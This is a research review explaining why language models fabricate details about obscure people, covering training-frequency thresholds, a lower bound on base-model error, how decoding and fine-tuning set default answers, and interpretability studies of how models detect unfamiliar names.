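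Shared names distort measures of frequency too. Some researchers in Li's sample seemed to be highly cited but unknown to most models. Several of their citation counts turned out to come from namesakes in fields such as chemistry and medicine. A shared name can also hide an error. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a biography that combines two men called Dick Hanley and still gets a perfect FActScore, because Wikipedia supports each statement for one man or the other.

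A common name may also make a person harder for a model to learn about. After accounting for citations, Li found that models recognised 22.6% of researchers with common East Asian names and 44.6% of those with unique names. Other differences between the groups could explain part of this gap. Experiments with invented people avoid the problem, since the researchers can make every name unique and know exactly what text the model was trained on.

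### What a model learns from one biography

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. They trained a small model from scratch on six-sentence biographies of everyone, then trained it to answer questions about half the people and tested it on the other half. To answer correctly, the model had to retrieve a fact that had appeared only in a biography.

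In the simplest version, each person had one biography, and the facts always came in the same order. The model processed each biography 540 times and could reproduce the text almost perfectly, yet it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, because they always came straight after the name. The next table shows how much varying the text helped.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
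|---|---|
| One, with the same sentence order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five in different wordings, all in the same order | 41% |
| Five in the same wording, in random orders | 70% |
| Five in different wordings and random orders | 96.6% |

To explain these results, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict the facts from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. When each person had one fixed biography, a classifier could predict the employer only just before the text named it. The model had learned to produce the employer from the birth date, university and other details that came before it. A question that contained only the person's name supplied none of those details, so the model did not produce the answer. When each person had five varied biographies, the model learned to connect each fact to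 the name itself, and classifiers could predict all six facts almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them.

Other people's biographies can supply much of this variety. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, without changing the single biography each original person had. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. General text from books and Wikipedia did not have this effect, which suggests that the additional biographies have to resemble the ones they help with. Including questions and answers about half the people in the first stage of training also raised accuracy on the other half, to 86.6%, even with one biography per person.

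A single staff page about Tarcsafi might therefore be more useful to a model than the 9.7% result suggests, as long as many better-documented people have similar pages. The facts on it would still need to be repeated in training. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a later part of the same series, found that models could store about two bits of information per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact. Any statement of a fact counts as an exposure, whatever its wording, so one pass through a web corpus may contain a million exposures to the capital of the United States. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) likewise found that the number of facts a model could store rose with repeated training and levelled off only after about 1,000 passes.

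### Thresholds

Real training text contains far more than biographies, and a model has limited capacity for all of it. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied this competition for capacity by mixing invented biographies with ordinary web text. They varied the share of biographies and measured how many of the biographical facts each model could complete.

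Accuracy rose abruptly once biographies made up a large enough share of the training text. For a model with 70 million parameters trained on biographies of 320,000 invented people, accuracy stayed near zero when the share was 10–25% and began to rise steadily only above 30%. For a model with 410 million parameters and biographies of 1.28 million people, accuracy stayed near zero up to a share of 30%, then reached 80% when the share was 40%.

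Longer training did little to help below the threshold. At a share of 20%, the researchers continued until the larger model had processed each biography about 200 times and the smaller one about 3,000 times, but both still scored near zero. Reducing the number of people could help, however. When Gu and colleagues removed half of the 1.28 million people, so that each remaining biography appeared more often, accuracy rose from near zero to 37%. It was 40% when they kept 56% of the people, but near zero when they kept 62.5%.

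Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing two uses of a model's capacity. Training reduces the average prediction error over all the text. If statements of a fact make up a share f of that text, each bit of capacity spent on the fact reduces the error in proportion to f. A bit spent on general web text also reduces the error, but by less and less as the model grows. If M is the model's capacity, this second gain is proportional to 1/M^(α+1), where α describes how quickly error on web text falls with size. It pays to store the fact only when the first gain is larger than the second, so the lowest frequency at which a model will learn it is:

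threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

The researchers used the error on web text to estimate α at about 0.28, which gives an exponent of 1.28. In a separate experiment with 10,000 people of varying frequency, they measured an exponent of 1.15. With an exponent of 1.15, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare. Results on PopQA were similar, as larger models in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families could generally answer reliably about less popular subjects than smaller ones could.

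A threshold that depends on model size helps explain why BLOOM-176B could answer some questions with about ten relevant documents in its training data, while a model with 70 million parameters failed after 3,000 exposures. BLOOM may also have guessed some answers correctly. The exact percentages from these experiments should not be applied to current models. The researchers saw similar jumps in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but leading models are much larger, and biographies make up a far smaller share of real training text than of the text used in the experiments. Wikipedia, for example, accounts for less than 0.1% of the training data of the open model OLMo 2.

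Abrupt thresholds are compatible with the gradual curves that Kandpal and colleagues found. Gu and colleagues point out that real facts vary in difficulty and may have different thresholds. If each fact becomes learnable at a different frequency, average accuracy over thousands of questions will rise smoothly, even though a model may have learned a given fact about one person well or hardly at all.

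### Facts that appear only once

Even an ideal learner would make mistakes about rare people. Kalai and colleagues proved a lower limit on the error rate of a base model, extending a 2024 theorem by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala to cover prompts and answers of "I don't know".

The newer theorem applies to what they call arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of equally likely possibilities, and the answer to one question reveals nothing about the answer to another. The training examples either give the correct answer or abstain, and never contain a mistake. The test questions come up with the same frequencies as the training questions. Under these assumptions, with a probability of at least 99%:

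error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and s, the singleton rate, is the number of questions answered exactly once divided by N. E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares two totals for the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/E: how often the model produces them and how often they occur in the training data.

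Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them give a birthday that appears nowhere else in the text, so the singleton rate is 20%. The second term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5, so a well-calibrated base model must get at least 18% of birthday questions wrong. With only one million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term would be nearly 12 points, and the minimum error rate would drop to about 8%. The short version of the theorem, that the error rate is at least the share of facts seen once, is therefore a good approximation only for large amounts of text.

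Facts seen once determine the error rate, even for a learner that remembers them perfectly, because they indicate how many facts the training text has missed. Alan Turing showed that the share of observations seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. If a fifth of the birthday statements concern people whose birthday appears only once, about a fifth of further statements would concern people whose birthday is not in the training text. The model can only guess those birthdays, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

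A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know" in response to every new name, but it would then say so far more often than its training text does, and pretraining discourages such a difference. The theorem represents this difference as δ, which must be large for any model that makes fewer errors than the limit otherwise allows. Kalai and colleagues therefore describe errors as inevitable only for base models, since post-training can teach a model to abstain.

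The limit also can't be raised much, because the researchers describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most about s. That algorithm memorizes every fact after one example, and real models rarely learn so efficiently. In the experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li and by Gu and colleagues, models failed to retrieve facts that had appeared hundreds of times in their training text. Their error rate on arbitrary facts could therefore be well above the singleton rate, and any mistakes in the training text would add to it.

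The theorem bounds how often a base model errs but doesn't predict which wrong answer it will give. All 364 wrong birthdays count equally as errors. Birthplaces, degrees and employers don't meet the theorem's assumptions, because their possible values are not equally likely. If the training text never gave Tarcsafi's birthplace, a model could guess any of thousands of towns, and the theorem gives no reason to expect Budapest rather than Lima.

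## Why is the gap filled with typical details?

The training loss, which is the average penalty for a model's predictions, gives a reason to expect Budapest. If a name carries no information about a birthplace, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each birthplace occurs among people of the same description.

To see why, let p(v) be the share of such people in the training text who have the value v, and let q(v) be the probability that the model gives to v. Then:

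average loss = −Σ p(v) ln q(v) = H + D

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

D = Σ p(v) ln [p(v) / q(v)]

H, the entropy of p, measures how varied the people are and doesn't depend on the model. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true shares. Because ln x is never larger than x − 1, D is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. So a model with no information about the individual minimizes its loss by reproducing p, and its loss then equals H.

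The description includes every cue in the text so far. After a Hungarian-looking name and a mention of transformers, p is the distribution of birthplaces among electrical engineers with Hungarian names, weighted by how much text there is about each engineer. An engineer with a thousand pages counts a thousand times as much as an engineer with one. Engineers with published biographies also probably hold more doctorates than other engineers. A model's defaults should therefore lean towards the careers of prominent people.

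### An example with three awards

Suppose everyone in a profession holds exactly one of three awards, with 40% holding A, 30% B and 30% C. The entropy is about 1.09, so no model that knows nothing about the individuals can have a lower average loss. A model that gave A a probability of 90%, and B and C 5% each, would have an average loss of 1.84, because its loss would be about 3 for each of the 60% of people who hold B or C.

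The answer also depends on the decoding method, the rule for using these probabilities to pick each token. If the software samples from the probabilities, about 400 of 1,000 unfamiliar members of the profession will be given A, and about 300 each will be given B and C, as in reality. If it always picks the most likely answer, which is called greedy decoding, all 1,000 will be given A. The invented population is then more uniform than the real one, even though the model's probabilities are exactly right. When people rely on a category average to remember birth years, their answers bunch together in a similar way.

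Many systems use a setting between these two, called the temperature. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the shares in the example become 47%, 26.5% and 26.5%. As the temperature approaches zero, the method becomes greedy decoding.

Sampling gives out each award in the right proportion, but mostly to the wrong people. It is correct 34% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²), compared with 40% for greedy decoding. A benchmark that only counts correct answers therefore scores greedy decoding higher, even though it gives everyone the same award.

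The effect is stronger over a whole biography. Suppose that 40% of people have the most common birthplace, 40% have the most common degree and 40% have the most common award, and that the three attributes are independent. Greedy decoding gives everyone all three common values, but only 6.4% of real people have that combination. Real attributes are not independent, and each new token depends on the text before it, including anything the model has invented. Once a model has written that Tarcsafi was born in Budapest, a Hungarian university becomes more likely in the next sentence.

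### Learning the population before the individual

In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved that a simplified model goes through a stage in training when it has learned which answers are typical but not which one is correct. In their task, each sequence contains a subject (such as France) and a relation (such as "capital") among irrelevant tokens, and the model has to predict the answer. The proof assumes many more subjects than relations, so each relation appears far more often in training than each subject. The weights for relations grow first, while those for subjects stay close to zero. During this stage, the model's predictions come close to the distribution of answers for the relation alone. Asked for the capital of France, it names a random country's capital.

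Nichani and colleagues call this the "hallucination" stage. They also observed it in a small training run with 16 subjects, four relations and up to eight answers per relation, although the proof requires at least 128 subjects for a task of that shape. The loss levelled off at the logarithm of eight, the loss from guessing evenly among eight answers, and later fell to zero.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found the same order of learning in a more realistic model. They adapted Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, usually using 64,000 people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and a degree subject. They trained a model with 44 million parameters for 16,000 steps, during which it processed about 32 biographies of each person. No biography appeared twice, because the sentences varied in wording and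 order. The tests used wordings that had not appeared in that person's training biographies.

They measured the loss only on the attribute values and compared it with the no-knowledge baseline, which is the entropy of those values. Because they drew values evenly from lists, the baseline for each listed attribute is the natural logarithm of its list's length. This is about 6.7 for birthplace, which has 800 possible cities, and 4.6 for degree subject, which has 100 options.

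Training had three phases. In a very short first phase, the model learned which values each attribute can take and how common they are, and its loss fell to the no-knowledge baseline. The loss then plateaued for a long time, during which the model could predict almost no one's details correctly. In the last phase, the model gradually learned which details belonged to which person. Models with up to 400 million parameters showed a similar pattern, as did one with a recurrent architecture instead of attention.

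In tests with populations from 4,000 to 256,000, the plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Zucchet and colleagues think this supports a statistical explanation. A model needs several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the details go with the name, and in a population twice as large, those biographies are twice as far apart.

The model also changed during the plateau, although its loss did not. A model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Early in training, the model gave little attention to the person's name when predicting a detail, and more to the words that showed which kind of detail came next. Attention to the name rose during the plateau.

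To test whether this mattered, the researchers trained a new model from scratch but gave it the attention patterns of an older one. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. With patterns from the first 500 or 1,000 steps, it learned more slowly than with patterns from an untrained model. Learning to guess an answer from the kind of detail asked for therefore delayed learning about individuals.

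The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, as they do in real text. This partly explains why adding "celebrities" helped Allen-Zhu and Li's model learn about everyone else. By the time a real model is trained on the only page about Tarcsafi, it has probably learned from better-documented people to predict details from names.

The experiment's results show that a model learns the distribution of values before it learns about individuals. They can't show that it favours common values over rare ones, because every city was equally common and so no birthplace was typical. The argument for that step relies so far on the mathematics of the loss.

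### Overconfidence about unknown people

When a model invents details about an unknown person, it can favor particular values more than their frequency in the population justifies. Zucchet and colleagues tested a model on 16,000 people left out of its training. Once the model began to learn about the people in its training text, its loss on the excluded people rose above the no-knowledge baseline, which is the loss from predicting each value according to how common it is. The loss rose because the model was now giving high probabilities to particular details that were wrong.

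The table uses the awards to illustrate what such overconfidence might look like. It compares three models that have no information about the people in question. The last column gives the chance that two sampled answers about the same person agree.

| Probabilities for an unknown person | Average loss | Awards A, B and C when sampling | Awards A, B and C with greedy decoding | Same answer twice |
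|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30% and 30% for everyone | 1.09 | 40%, 30%, 30% | 100%, 0%, 0% | 34% |
| 90% on A for everyone | 1.84 | 90%, 5%, 5% | 100%, 0%, 0% | 82% |
| 90% on one award, which depends on the name | 2.01 | 39%, 30.5%, 30.5% | 40%, 30%, 30% | 82% |

The last row is for a model that favours A for 40% of names, B for 30% and C for 30%, regardless of which is true. This model has the highest loss, but the population it invents is about as varied as the real one. Overconfidence therefore doesn't have to make invented people more alike, and could instead lead a model to give each unknown name its own stable false biography.

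Zucchet and colleagues measured the model's loss and confidence but not the spread of the values it invented, so their results don't show which kind of overconfidence occurred. The results also don't show which people in the training text influence the predictions for a stranger. If people with similar names do, some details that look like defaults may be borrowed from them. The hypothesis that an answer depends only on the person's category might then hold on average over many names but fail for individual names.

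The model may have been confident about unfamiliar people because its training kept repeating the same 64,000 people, so a confident prediction from a name was usually correct. Real training text keeps introducing new names, which should discourage such confidence. However, gradually adding people to the training population had little effect on the result. The model was still less confident about unfamiliar people than about those it had learned, so it distinguished between them to some extent.

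This finding is compatible with the argument of Kalai and colleagues that base models are well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match how often they are right. The argument covers the training distribution as a whole, and a model can be calibrated overall and still be overconfident about names it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying all of a model's higher probabilities by the same factor and rescaling the rest. If this would lower the loss, training has not yet reached a minimum, and further training should make the correction.

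Calibration can also change after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a test in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers.

### How fine-tuning changes the default

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, and it is a large part of post-training. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that it gives a model a new default answer. Some fine-tuning examples ask for facts that the model never learned in pretraining. The model can't easily connect these questions to their answers, but it can still reduce its loss by learning what kind of answer they usually have. The researchers call the result an intelligent "blind guess":

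blind guess = the distribution P that minimises Σ loss(P, target)

The sum covers only the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, and P must be the same for all of them. When the targets are written answers, the solution is the mix of answers in those examples. The calculation is the same as for the awards, with the unfamiliar examples in place of the profession.

Kang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on two versions of a set of multiple-choice questions. In the first, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, while the answers to familiar ones were still spread evenly over all four letters. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards guessing evenly among the four letters, and the second towards guessing B half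 the time and C the other half.

They then relabelled trivia questions. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. When the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model instead gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar. Another model, trained with just as many "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. The difference came from which questions had the label, and later work on abstention training builds on this finding.

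Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also lost 3 points, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, since a guess might at least be right. It increasingly abstained when there was no penalty for doing so. Guessing then improves the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 60%.

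For longer answers, fine-tuning can teach a model how much detail to give as well as which details. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on film and book plots, then asked it about *Sam and Friends*, which was actually a television puppet show by Jim Henson. The model described a small, yellow, furry dog living with a boy named Jimmy. Its plots for unfamiliar titles were about as detailed as those for familiar ones, but less accurate. A model fine-tuned on full biographies of obscure engineers might learn to give a birthplace and a doctorate whether or not it had learned those facts.

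The theory describes questions about which a model knows nothing, but Kang and colleagues say that many real questions concern partly familiar things, and that they have no precise account of these cases. They also tested models fine-tuned for a single task, whereas a general assistant's fine-tuning data contain many kinds of unfamiliar examples.

The default can even displace facts a model has learned. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, give the example of a model that answers "actor" when asked someone's occupation, because the word is often associated with occupations. They proved that in a one-layer model, fine-tuning on weakly stored facts can shift attention from the name to the question's wording. The model then gives a generic answer even though the right one is still in its weights. Weakly stored facts are the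 easiest to suppress this way.

Ghosal and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on either the better-known or the lesser-known half of a set of questions, all with true answers. Training on the better-known half gave 4 to 7% higher accuracy on three benchmarks. In their theory, this advantage holds even for test questions about obscure subjects, so training a model on true facts about little-known people could make it worse at recalling facts about them.

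Fine-tuning can favour uncommon answers. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (2023) describes a "Frequency Shock", in which fine-tuned models gave rare answers too often if these had appeared in the fine-tuning data, and common answers too seldom if they had not appeared there often enough. A model's default answer can therefore be typical of a few thousand fine-tuning examples without being typical of people in general.

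### Later tests of the fine-tuning account

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested the role of attention with 3,000 invented people who each had a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university. They trained a model on facts about 2,000 of them and then fine-tuned it on questions. When all the questions about one attribute concerned people who were not in the earlier training, the model's accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people who were, and its attention to their names also fell.

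Even a few unfamiliar examples severely reduced accuracy if the model saw no familiar examples of the same attribute. Mixing in familiar examples made the drop smaller. This fits the idea that the model guesses without using the name, because it can ignore the name without doing worse only if the name never helps. Adding known facts at the end of fine-tuning restored attention to names and most of the lost accuracy.

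Dang and colleagues also found that the damage spread more to tasks with similar wording than to tasks with similar meaning. After training on unfamiliar facts, performance fell by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning in different words. A stock phrase such as "received a Ph.D. in" could therefore trigger a default detail wherever it occurs.

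*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) complicates this account. It compares three explanations for why models forget facts when they learn new ones: the models learn to guess, they run out of capacity, or new facts interfere with similar old ones. To tell these apart, the researchers taught a model the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names.

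After the model learned a million new facts, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points when the new names were realistic and by no more than 4 when they were codes. With 10,000 facts, the drop was 10.3 points for realistic names and 2.1 for codes, with names that mixed the two in between. Learning to guess can't alone explain the difference, because both kinds of name should then have reduced accuracy equally. Limited capacity doesn't explain it either, because the model had learned the same number of facts in both cases.

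Kaplan and colleagues conclude that a new fact mainly disturbs facts about similar names. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, a model may place Milan there. Errors like this come from a new fact about a similar name, not from a general default. Zucchet and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning a model on new people quickly damaged what it knew about the old ones. They traced the damage mainly to the layers that store facts. The model's attention patterns hardly changed, unlike those in Dang and colleagues' experiment.

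These results are compatible with those of Kang and colleagues, because Kaplan and colleagues tested questions that a model could answer before fine-tuning, whereas the blind guess concerns questions that it never could. Both processes could contribute to a false biography. For example, a model might give an unknown engineer a default degree, and give a slightly known one the employer of someone with a similar name.

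### Why models invent details instead of repeating themselves

A model that has run out of facts could also repeat itself or produce nonsense. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) treats these behaviours and fluent invention as alternative "fallbacks". The main test used 95 questions with short lists of correct answers, but prompted models to give 25 answers to each. One prompt called for 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five.

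The Pythia models differ in size but share the same training text. Small Pythia models mostly repeated earlier answers, while large ones invented new answers. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters mainly repeated itself after two to four billion tokens of training, and with more training it gave more correct answers and more invented ones. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions also repeated themselves less and invented more.

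The researchers then replaced the subjects of similar questions with made-up names, as in a prompt for 25 manga by the non-existent artist Haru Tanemura. Invented answers accounted for about 15% of the lists from Pythia models with under a billion parameters and over 30% of the lists from larger ones. None of the models declined to answer.

A likely reason for this order is that inventing an answer requires more learning than repeating one. A model can repeat an answer by copying the text in front of it, but it can only invent a believable manga title if it has learned what such titles are like. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiment, a model learned general patterns like this long before it learned about individuals. Stronger models therefore have better patterns to guess from as well as more facts.

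Sampling does not solve the problem. When Ivgi and colleagues raised the temperature for a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, it repeated itself less but invented more and gave fewer correct answers. Instructions or examples showing the models how to stop made little difference to Pythia, while Llama 3 often changed the subject instead of adding false answers. Wang and Song's test with invented names showed that current models decline far more often. The older results are therefore better evidence of what a model produces when it continues than of how often it will continue.

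The same order appeared within single answers. Almost without exception, a model first gave the correct items it could produce, then invented others, and finally repeated itself. In biographies of very rarely mentioned people, larger Pythia models wrote more statements than smaller ones, and a larger share of their statements were false. If a model has learned only that Tarcsafi worked on transformers and is asked for a full biography, it will probably run out of facts in the first sentence. It can then fill several more sentences with plausible details before it starts to repeat itself.

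## What happens inside a model when it meets a little-known name?

A model writes just as fluently when it has no more facts to recall about Tarcsafi, so its text doesn't show where recall ended. Researchers can learn more from its activations, which they can read, block or replace while the model completes a sentence, and they can compare what happens after famous and obscure names.

### How a model recalls a known fact

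A language model passes text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen in the models discussed here. For each token it keeps a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer adds to that vector. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The model predicts the next token from the vector for the last token, so in the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", information about Beats Music must reach the vector for "by".

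Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this route in GPT-2 and GPT-J, using only prompts that the models completed correctly. They found three steps:

1. Early layers build up a description of the subject at the last token of its name.
2. Attention brings the relation ("is owned by") to the last token of the prompt.
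3. Attention heads in later layers use the relation to pick the matching attribute ("Apple") out of the description.

Geva and colleagues measured the description by listing the 50 tokens that scored highest for the subject's vector at each layer and counting how many appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share that did approached 50% in the later layers. For the composer Ferruccio Busoni, GPT-J's list included "music", "piano" and "composition". They concluded that most of the description came from the MLPs, because switching off the MLPs in ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2 cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

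The researchers then stopped the last token from attending to other parts of the prompt. Blocking its attention to the name in middle and later layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, while blocking its attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35–45%. The answers that attention heads extracted ranked only about 1,000th on average when tokens were ranked by the subject's own vector, so the heads had to promote one attribute over hundreds of other candidates.

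These averages may include some guesses, since Saynova and colleagues found that many correct completions by the same version of GPT-2 probably relied on heuristics.

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a similar sequence as the standard account, but the details vary between models. In Qwen-based models, for example, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early attention layers contributed more to recall than the MLPs did.

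Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the fewest layers that a name has to pass through for the model to recall a fact. For prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they sent the vector for "Angela Merkel" through a few chosen layers of LLaMA 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B and filled the skipped layers with activations for "Bill Gates". For most facts, the models needed several layers, not all adjacent. They usually also had a longer backup route through deeper layers, so a fact about a person has no single location in the weights.

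The order of the steps seems more stable. Across four architectures, *Relation Before Entity* (2026) found that the relation takes effect at the last token in middle layers, and the particular subject only in late layers. The model therefore represents the kind of answer required, such as a town, before information about the person reaches that token.

After an unknown name, the early layers have no learned description to add, though they may add what the spelling suggests, such as a Hungarian origin. The requested relation, such as place of birth, still reaches the last token, but the attention heads have little to extract about the person, so the prediction depends mostly on the wording of the prompt. In this situation, the training loss favours answers that are typical for people of the same description.

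### Signals of a familiar name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that a model's activations also indicate whether a name is familiar. They asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers discarded the cases in between.

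They analysed the activations with sparse autoencoders, which express a vector as a sum of a few "directions" from a large learned dictionary. Many directions correspond to a recognisable concept. For each one, they compared how often it was active on the two groups of names:

separation = share of known names − share of unknown names

For all four types of entity, some directions were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. The directions that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers. One direction for known names was active on LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*. Its counterpart for unknown names was active on a player called Wilson Brown, the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and a non-existent film, *20 Angry Men*.

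Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these directions affect behaviour by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to a model's activations as it runs. Adding the unknown-name direction made the chat version of the smaller Gemma model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss.

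Steering also changed recall. The heads that extract attributes normally attend more to a known name than to an unknown one, but adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention even to famous names. An unfamiliar name may therefore weaken recall both by supplying a poor description and by reducing how much the model draws on that description.

The researchers found the directions in the base model, which had not yet been through the post-training that teaches refusals. Post-training apparently connected this existing signal of familiarity to refusals.

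### How a half-familiar name can unlock an answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the link between familiarity and refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They replaced its MLPs with an approximate copy made of 30 million features, many with a recognisable meaning, and traced how the features influenced one another. They checked the results by changing the features' activity in the original model.

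When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologised and declined to answer because the name was unfamiliar. A group of "can't answer" features promoted this reply. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activated this group, so refusal seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names also activated by default in response to a personal name. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed both groups, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, Claude named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess.

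The known-answer features can respond to a familiar name even when the model lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer. When asked for a paper by the less famous Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, Claude declined to name one.

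The model credited Karpathy with a paper that other people wrote, but the paper is also typical of the field. Lindsey and colleagues point out that once the model has committed to answering, we should expect a plausible guess. The model could therefore be more likely to invent details about an engineer who appears on a few dozen web pages than about one who appears on none. Those pages might make the name familiar enough to switch off the refusal without teaching the model where the engineer was born.

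This account is incomplete. The researchers had to push the features far beyond their normal activity to get clear effects. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Claude refuse the question about Jordan. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Familiarity without refusal

Studies from 2026 confirm that models carry a strong signal of familiarity, but their findings differ on how it affects refusals. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) repeated the steering experiment with the unknown-name direction in Gemma 2 2B. Abstentions on 400 questions about unknown entities rose from 33% to 79%, but the steering pushed the direction's activity above any level the model reached without intervention. When they set it near the top of its natural range, abstentions rose by only 1.5 percentage points, a change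 that could be due to chance.

Che and Li also compared common names with their rare aliases, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". The model was 11.2 points more accurate with the common name. Copying the whole vector for the common name into the question with the alias recovered almost all of that gain, but copying only the activity of the known-name direction recovered none of it. So the information needed for recall is in the vector at the name, but not in this one direction alone.

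Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar gap between detecting invented entities and refusing to answer. From the fifth layer of Gemma 2 2B onwards, a simple classifier could separate real from invented entities perfectly. One direction in the model's activations separated the two groups almost perfectly, but it was nearly at right angles to the direction that produced refusals. The angles were similar in three other models. Adding a second separating direction, computed from each group's average activations, even made refusals less common.

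A model can also have an internal signal that a name is obscure and still almost never refuse to answer. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models on famous, obscure and invented names. The study measured separation by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before the models wrote a word, their activations separated famous from obscure real names with an AUROC of 0.96–1.00. Yet the models refused only twice in 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of which were about obscure or invented people.

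In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), Gemma-4-12B was the only one of twelve models that refused without intervention. Steering it along a familiarity direction could raise its refusal rate for well-known names from 24% to 100%, or lower the rate for unknown names from 73% to zero. In the models adapted to Polish, the familiarity signal rose with a person's or place's page views on Polish Wikipedia, but in the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models it hardly did.

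Claude's default refusal may also be less general than it looks. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models questions they couldn't properly answer, such as questions about a passage that lacked the answer. The parts of the models that favoured answering acted in earlier layers than the parts that favoured abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the result. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, and amplifying the abstention parts a thousandfold made little difference. These models seem to answer by default, whereas Claude seems to refuse by default, although the questions were not about obscure people.

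### Fabrications that depend on the name

A false answer can come from an association with the person's name, or mostly from the wording of the question. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. A model might give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the name and the city often appear together. It might give Portland as the unknown Brenda Johnston's birthplace without any such association.

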